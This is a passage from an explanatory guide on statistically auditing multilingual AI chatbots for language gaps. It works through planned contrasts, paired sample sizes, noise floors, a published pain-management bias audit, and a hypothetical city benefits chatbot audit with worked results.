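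The structure of the statistical model also matters. *DEPART* (2026) starts with overall and pairwise tests, then uses a multilevel model to separate differences between languages that hold across AI models and tests from those specific to one AI model or test. Davey and colleagues included terms for both AI model and language when they looked for features of a language that predict how repetitive the answers are. Without the language term, their analysis would have treated 13 languages as hundreds of independent observations.

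*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies similar methods to 22 models and three tests, one of them multilingual. It finds that these methods often give more precise estimates than simple averages, but rely on more assumptions. An auditor should therefore publish the raw scores beside the multilevel estimates.

### A procedure for conflicting results

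An auditor whose overall and separate results disagree can take these steps in order:

1. *Report the planned comparisons, whatever the overall test gives.* If the auditor had named Swahili beforehand, the headline would be that Swahili scored 9 points lower, with an interval from about 2 to 16. The overall p-value of 0.29 would go in the same paragraph, with a sentence on dilution. Several planned comparisons need a correction.
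2. *Look at the result for every cell.* If the gaps point in opposite directions, report each one before any average, and check that each coefficient measures what its label implies.
3. *Test differences directly.* Before writing that one chatbot has a larger gap than another, calculate the difference between the gaps and its interval. If that interval includes zero, describe both gaps without ranking them.
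4. *Repeat the analysis without each model and each language in turn.* If one of them decides the result, name it in the summary.
5. *Count the unplanned comparisons and correct for all of them.* The count should include those that the auditor looked at and decided not to publish. If only the overall test is significant, say that the languages differ and that the audit can't identify which.
6. *If nothing is significant, publish the intervals.* Claim equal service only if they lie inside an equivalence margin set in advance.
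7. *Retest any surprising gap with new questions.* If Swahili stood out only after the auditor saw the scores, a second audit could compare it with the same reference languages. Swahili would then be a planned comparison, and the new data could support an ordinary p-value.

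## Planning a new audit, with worked numbers

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about food, housing and childcare benefits in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Haitian Creole. The supplier offers a version built on a newer model. For each language, the city has to decide whether the new version can answer residents by itself or staff should take over. The city and its figures are hypothetical.

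### Outcomes, margins and planned contrasts

The main outcome is the share of questions that get a correct and complete answer in the language of the question. A refusal, an error message or a reply in another language is a missing answer and counts as a failure.

The harm outcome is the share of answers with a serious error, meaning advice that could cause an eligible household to lose money or miss a deadline. Before testing starts, a panel of residents, caseworkers and interpreters agrees on three rules:

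- Service in a language is equivalent to English if the whole 95% interval for the gap in correct answers lies within 5 percentage points in either direction.
- The 95% interval for any increase in serious errors over English must end below 2 points. The panel has to be willing to defend that figure, which would allow almost 200 extra serious errors per 10,000 questions.
- No language may have serious errors in more than 3% of its answers.

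The three planned contrasts compare Spanish, Vietnamese and Haitian Creole each with English in the new version, using Holm's correction. Two secondary analyses test whether each gap has changed since the current version and whether it differs between types of question. The city publishes the dated plan and analysis code before it collects any answers.

### What to cross, hold constant and sample

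| Feature | Treatment | In this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Crossed | English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Haitian Creole |
| Question type | Crossed | Routine (how to apply) and problem (a benefit has stopped) |
| Chatbot version | Crossed | Current and new |
| Settings, instructions and web page | Held constant | The ones residents will use |
| Questions | Sampled | 640 from the benefits phone line, half of each type |
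| Translators | Sampled | Two per language, each given a random half of the questions to translate |

Four languages, two chatbot versions and two question types make 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, with 320 questions in each. Every question goes to both versions in all four languages, which gives 5,120 responses. The city includes the current version because a smaller gap could mean better answers in Haitian Creole or worse ones in English. Half the questions are routine and half are about problems, the same split as in the city's calls, so the pooled result reflects what residents ask.

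The city takes 160 questions from callers in each language and translates them into the other three, so that the original questions are not all in English. Native speakers check the translations, and people check the model judge's scores separately in each language.

Miller advises against setting a chatbot's temperature (its randomness) to zero to get steadier answers, because this can change the score. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from one-third to 100% across questions. The model's average score is 67% at the normal setting but 75% at zero, where it always gives its likelier answer. If the chatbot is less certain in Haitian Creole than in English, setting the temperature to zero could shift one language's score more than the other's.

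*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing with the settings that the deployed system uses, mixing the conditions in random order, and recording the time of each response. If the city tested English on Monday and Vietnamese on Thursday, an unannounced update on Wednesday could look like a language gap.

### How many questions

Suppose the chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 75% in another language, and the city wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If each language had its own separate questions, the number needed per language would be:

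(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² = about 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With paired prompts, only the mismatched pairs matter. If 15% of pairs disagree (10% right only in English and 5% right only in the other language), the city needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² = about 470 pairs

The saving depends on how often the languages disagree.

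| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 15% | 470 |
| 25% | 785 |
| 35% | 1,100 |

If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, 35% of pairs would be mismatched at these accuracy rates, and pairing would not reduce the sample size needed. Commands such as Stata's *power pairedproportions* do this calculation from the two shares of mismatched pairs.

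The plan needs more than 470 questions because it has three contrasts. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 / 3, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of questions to about 630. Showing that two languages are equivalent within 5 points also takes about 630 questions, if they really are equal. If 3% of pairs have a serious error in only one language, about 590 pairs are needed for an 80% chance of meeting the 2-point limit for serious errors. The city therefore chooses 640 questions.

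These should be 640 different situations. If the city wrote four questions about each of 160 benefit rules, and the differences between languages had a correlation of 0.1 among questions about the same rule, the 640 questions would give only as much precision as about 490 independent ones.

The plan should also name the statistical test and the version to be used. McNemar's test, the usual choice for mismatched pairs, has several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version, the coin-toss calculation used earlier for chatbot A, has considerably less power than the standard large-sample version or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

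### Why interactions need larger samples

The city also wants to know whether the new version changed the language gap. Such a change is an interaction between language and version. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why this is much harder to measure than the average gap.

If the gap in each version has a standard error of 1.5 points, the average of the two gaps has a standard error of 1.5 / √2 = 1.06, because some of the errors cancel out. The difference between them has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12, twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many questions, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times the sample.

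| Gap in current version | Gap in new version | Average gap | Change in gap | Questions needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points | 235 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 940 |
| 3.75 | 6.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 3,770 |

Detecting the 5-point average gap takes about 235 questions in every row, again assuming that 15% of pairs disagree.

These numbers assume that a question's language difference in one version is uncorrelated with its difference in the other. The city puts the same questions to both versions, so the real requirement may be lower. If the correlation were 0.3, detecting a 5-point change would take about 660 questions and detecting the average gap about 305, a ratio of just over two.

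An audit with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Gelman's simulation also shows that when such an interaction reaches significance, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value. The city should therefore publish the interval for the change in each gap and not base its decision on whether the change is significant.

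The audit is even less able to detect differences between question types, because each type has its own 320 questions. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8.6 points between the gaps for routine and problem questions. The 14-point difference in the election audit is larger than that, but the 4-point difference that remained under more lenient scoring is not.

### More questions or more runs

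The less a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the less repeated runs help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model.

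This is compatible with Wang's finding that randomness usually adds more variation than the choice of questions in paired comparisons. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for each model's own score, which varies mostly because some problems are much harder than others. A paired comparison cancels the difficulty that both sides share, so randomness makes up more of the remaining variation. A language audit is also a paired comparison, but Wang compared models rather than languages, so the city should run a pilot to see which source of variation is larger for its own chatbot.

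In the pilot, the new version answers 100 questions three times each in English and Haitian Creole. The city counts how often two answers to an identical prompt differ, one right and one wrong. This rate is the noise floor. Suppose it averages 6% across the two languages, while English and Haitian Creole answers to the same question differ 15% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected disagreement = average noise floor + average squared difference in the chance of a correct answer

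So 6 of the 15 percentage points come from randomness, and 9 come from questions on which the chatbot's chance of being right depends on the language. Those differences may favour either language. Because the formula squares them, a 5-point disadvantage on every question would add only 0.05², or a quarter of a percentage point, to the disagreement rate. A rate close to the noise floor is therefore not evidence of equal service. To detect a disparity, the auditor has to count how many mismatches favour each language.

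A pilot with only a few questions can mislead. Bellibatlu and colleagues had an AI system make decisions about invented patients, then repeated each case unchanged to see how often the decisions differed anyway (the noise floor). The noise floor was 13.6% with four patients and 8.7% with sixteen. Among the sixteen, it ranged from 2.2% (sending a patient to intensive care) to 17.9% (caution about controlled drugs). They wanted enough cases to expect 25 mismatched pairs, which meant 184 cases by the first estimate and 289 by the second.

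The pilot also shows how to divide the budget. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most economical number of runs, which also works for a language gap:

best number of runs = √(randomness / variation between questions × cost of a question / cost of a run)

Caseworkers already have approved answers to most of the city's questions, so preparing and translating each question costs $60. Scoring one run of a question, in four languages and two versions, costs $40. The formula gives √(0.06 / 0.09 × 60 / 40) = 1, so the city should ask each question once and spend any remaining money on more questions. If a lawyer had to research every answer and each question cost $400 to prepare, the best number would be about 2.6 runs per question. The city could then match the precision of 640 questions asked once with 512 questions asked twice, and spend about 13% less.

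When Zhou and colleagues counted every run as a separate problem instead of averaging the runs, the intervals were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

Repeating some questions is still worthwhile because asking only once can miss a serious error. If the chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline one time in ten, asking once will miss the error 90% of the time, while asking ten times gives a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. The city therefore asks the 40 highest-stakes questions ten times each and reports those results separately.

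### The pain-management audit as a model of procedure

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) follows most of these steps. Young and Matthews indicated the patients' race and sex either with an explicit label or only through a name. The audit was in English only, but the procedure would suit a language audit well.

Young and Matthews used the medical case, not the response, as the unit of their main analysis. They averaged the differences within each case and then tested the averages. They wrote six cases themselves and took another 50 from an existing collection by a clinician. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which occurs when all six differences point the same way. No result from those six cases alone could have remained significant after correction for seven comparisons, however many times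 the models answered.

They also measured the noise floor, which is how often an answer changed when they asked the identical question again. Changing the patient's identity changed answers only slightly more often, by a median of half a percentage point. For each configuration they published the smallest difference the audit had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. The city's standard error is about 1.5 points, so its smallest detectable difference would be 4.3 points for a single comparison, or about 5 after the strictest step of Holm's correction.

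Every difference in the pain ratings passed the equivalence test at the one-point margin, but on the clinician's cases, 9 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid failed at a margin of 10 percentage points. Young and Matthews therefore describe the opioid results as showing no detected difference rather than proving equality.

One of their checks is particularly useful for translations. The model Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Each group had two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the white men's names, Greg Baker. If the audit had used only that name for white men, it might have reported a bias that did not exist. A language audit with one translator per language runs the same risk, so the city uses two. If the Vietnamese gap appears in only one translator's half of the questions, the translations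 are the likely cause.

The audit's weakest point is that Young and Matthews did not register it in advance. They wrote the final hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, and call the analyses exploratory. For the second study, they set the models, sample sizes and analysis script before data collection ended, but looked at interim results while testing the script. One corrected p-value then moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed, because the test used random draws and adding other models changed those draws. They fixed the method and recorded the change publicly. An auditor can avoid this problem by registering the code and the random seed, the number that determines the draws.

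Collecting 37,440 short responses from the paid services cost only $14.68, or about 0.04 cents each. For the city too, almost all the cost will come from the questions, translations and scoring.

### A results table and the conclusion it supports

The city's results for the new version could look like this:

| | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete, of 640 | 525 (82.0%) | 519 (81.1%) | 507 (79.2%) | 461 (72.0%) |
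| Gap from English in points (95% interval) | | −0.9 (−3.6 to +1.7) | −2.8 (−5.8 to +0.2) | −10.0 (−13.4 to −6.6) |
| Pairs right only in English / only in this language | | 41 / 35 | 57 / 39 | 96 / 32 |
| Serious errors | 10 (1.6%) | 11 (1.7%) | 14 (2.2%) | 27 (4.2%) |
| Increase over English in points (95% interval) | | +0.2 (−0.9 to +1.3) | +0.6 (−0.6 to +1.8) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |
| Missing answers | 6 (0.9%) | 8 (1.3%) | 11 (1.7%) | 34 (5.3%) |

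Miller recommends publishing the correlation between paired scores alongside each gap. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, readers can use the counts of mismatched pairs to calculate the correlation and check the intervals.

Each language leads to a different conclusion. The Spanish interval fits inside the 5-point margin. The Vietnamese interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin. The whole Haitian Creole interval is beyond it, and the language fails both rules on serious errors. The city could write:

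> The new version answered questions in Haitian Creole correctly 10 percentage points less often than the same questions in English (95% interval 7 to 13), and made 27 serious errors in Haitian Creole compared with 10 in English. Service in Spanish was equivalent to service in English within our 5-point margin. For Vietnamese, we could not establish either a gap or equal service, although serious errors stayed within our limits. These findings apply to the version and settings we tested and to the kinds of questions residents ask our phone line.

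A headline such as "chatbot worse for non-English speakers" would be wrong about Spanish. The three negative gaps all use the same English answers, so they aren't independent evidence. If the English score was high by chance, all three gaps are too large.

The missing answers suggest what to repair first. If most of the 34 in Haitian Creole were replies in French, the supplier could probably fix those more easily than gaps in the chatbot's knowledge of benefits. If the city had dropped missing answers, the Haitian Creole gap would have shrunk from 10.0 points to 6.7, and the results would have left out any French replies.

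The city also has to compare the new version with the current one. If the current version answered 66% of the Haitian Creole questions correctly and the new one answered 72%, keeping the current version for Haitian Creole speakers would give them worse answers. The better choice is to send their questions to staff who speak the language until the supplier has fixed the new version and the city has retested it.

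The city could run a larger Vietnamese audit with new questions. But if the true gap is 2.8 points, the audit would need about 2,500 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points. Releasing the Vietnamese service and having staff review a sample of its answers may be a better use of the money.

### When to repeat the audit

The city should repeat the full audit whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also run a new test after any change to the chatbot's instructions, its source documents, any translation software or the limit on answer length, because each could affect one language more than another. The same model can also behave differently on a different system. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 through an online service instead of on their own computer, it recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The cause is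 unclear because the two copies also differed in numerical precision and prompt format, but Young and Matthews conclude that an audit of one configuration does not certify another.

Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that companies update hosted models without changing the name that customers use, and recommend measuring the noise floor again whenever this may have happened. The city could require the supplier to give notice of updates in its contract, and also put 100 of the audit's questions to the chatbot every month in all four languages. If 15% of pairs are mismatched, this check would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 11 points in one language. It can therefore give the city a reason to run a full audit early, but a good result can't replace the full audit after an update.

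Each full repeat should include English, since an update that improves only the English answers also widens the gap. Caseworkers need to check the reference answers first, because benefit rules change and graders using an old answer key would mark correct replies as wrong. Half the questions should be ones the city has never published. If the chatbot improves only on the published half, the supplier has probably fixed only those answers, and residents who ask anything else may see little benefit.
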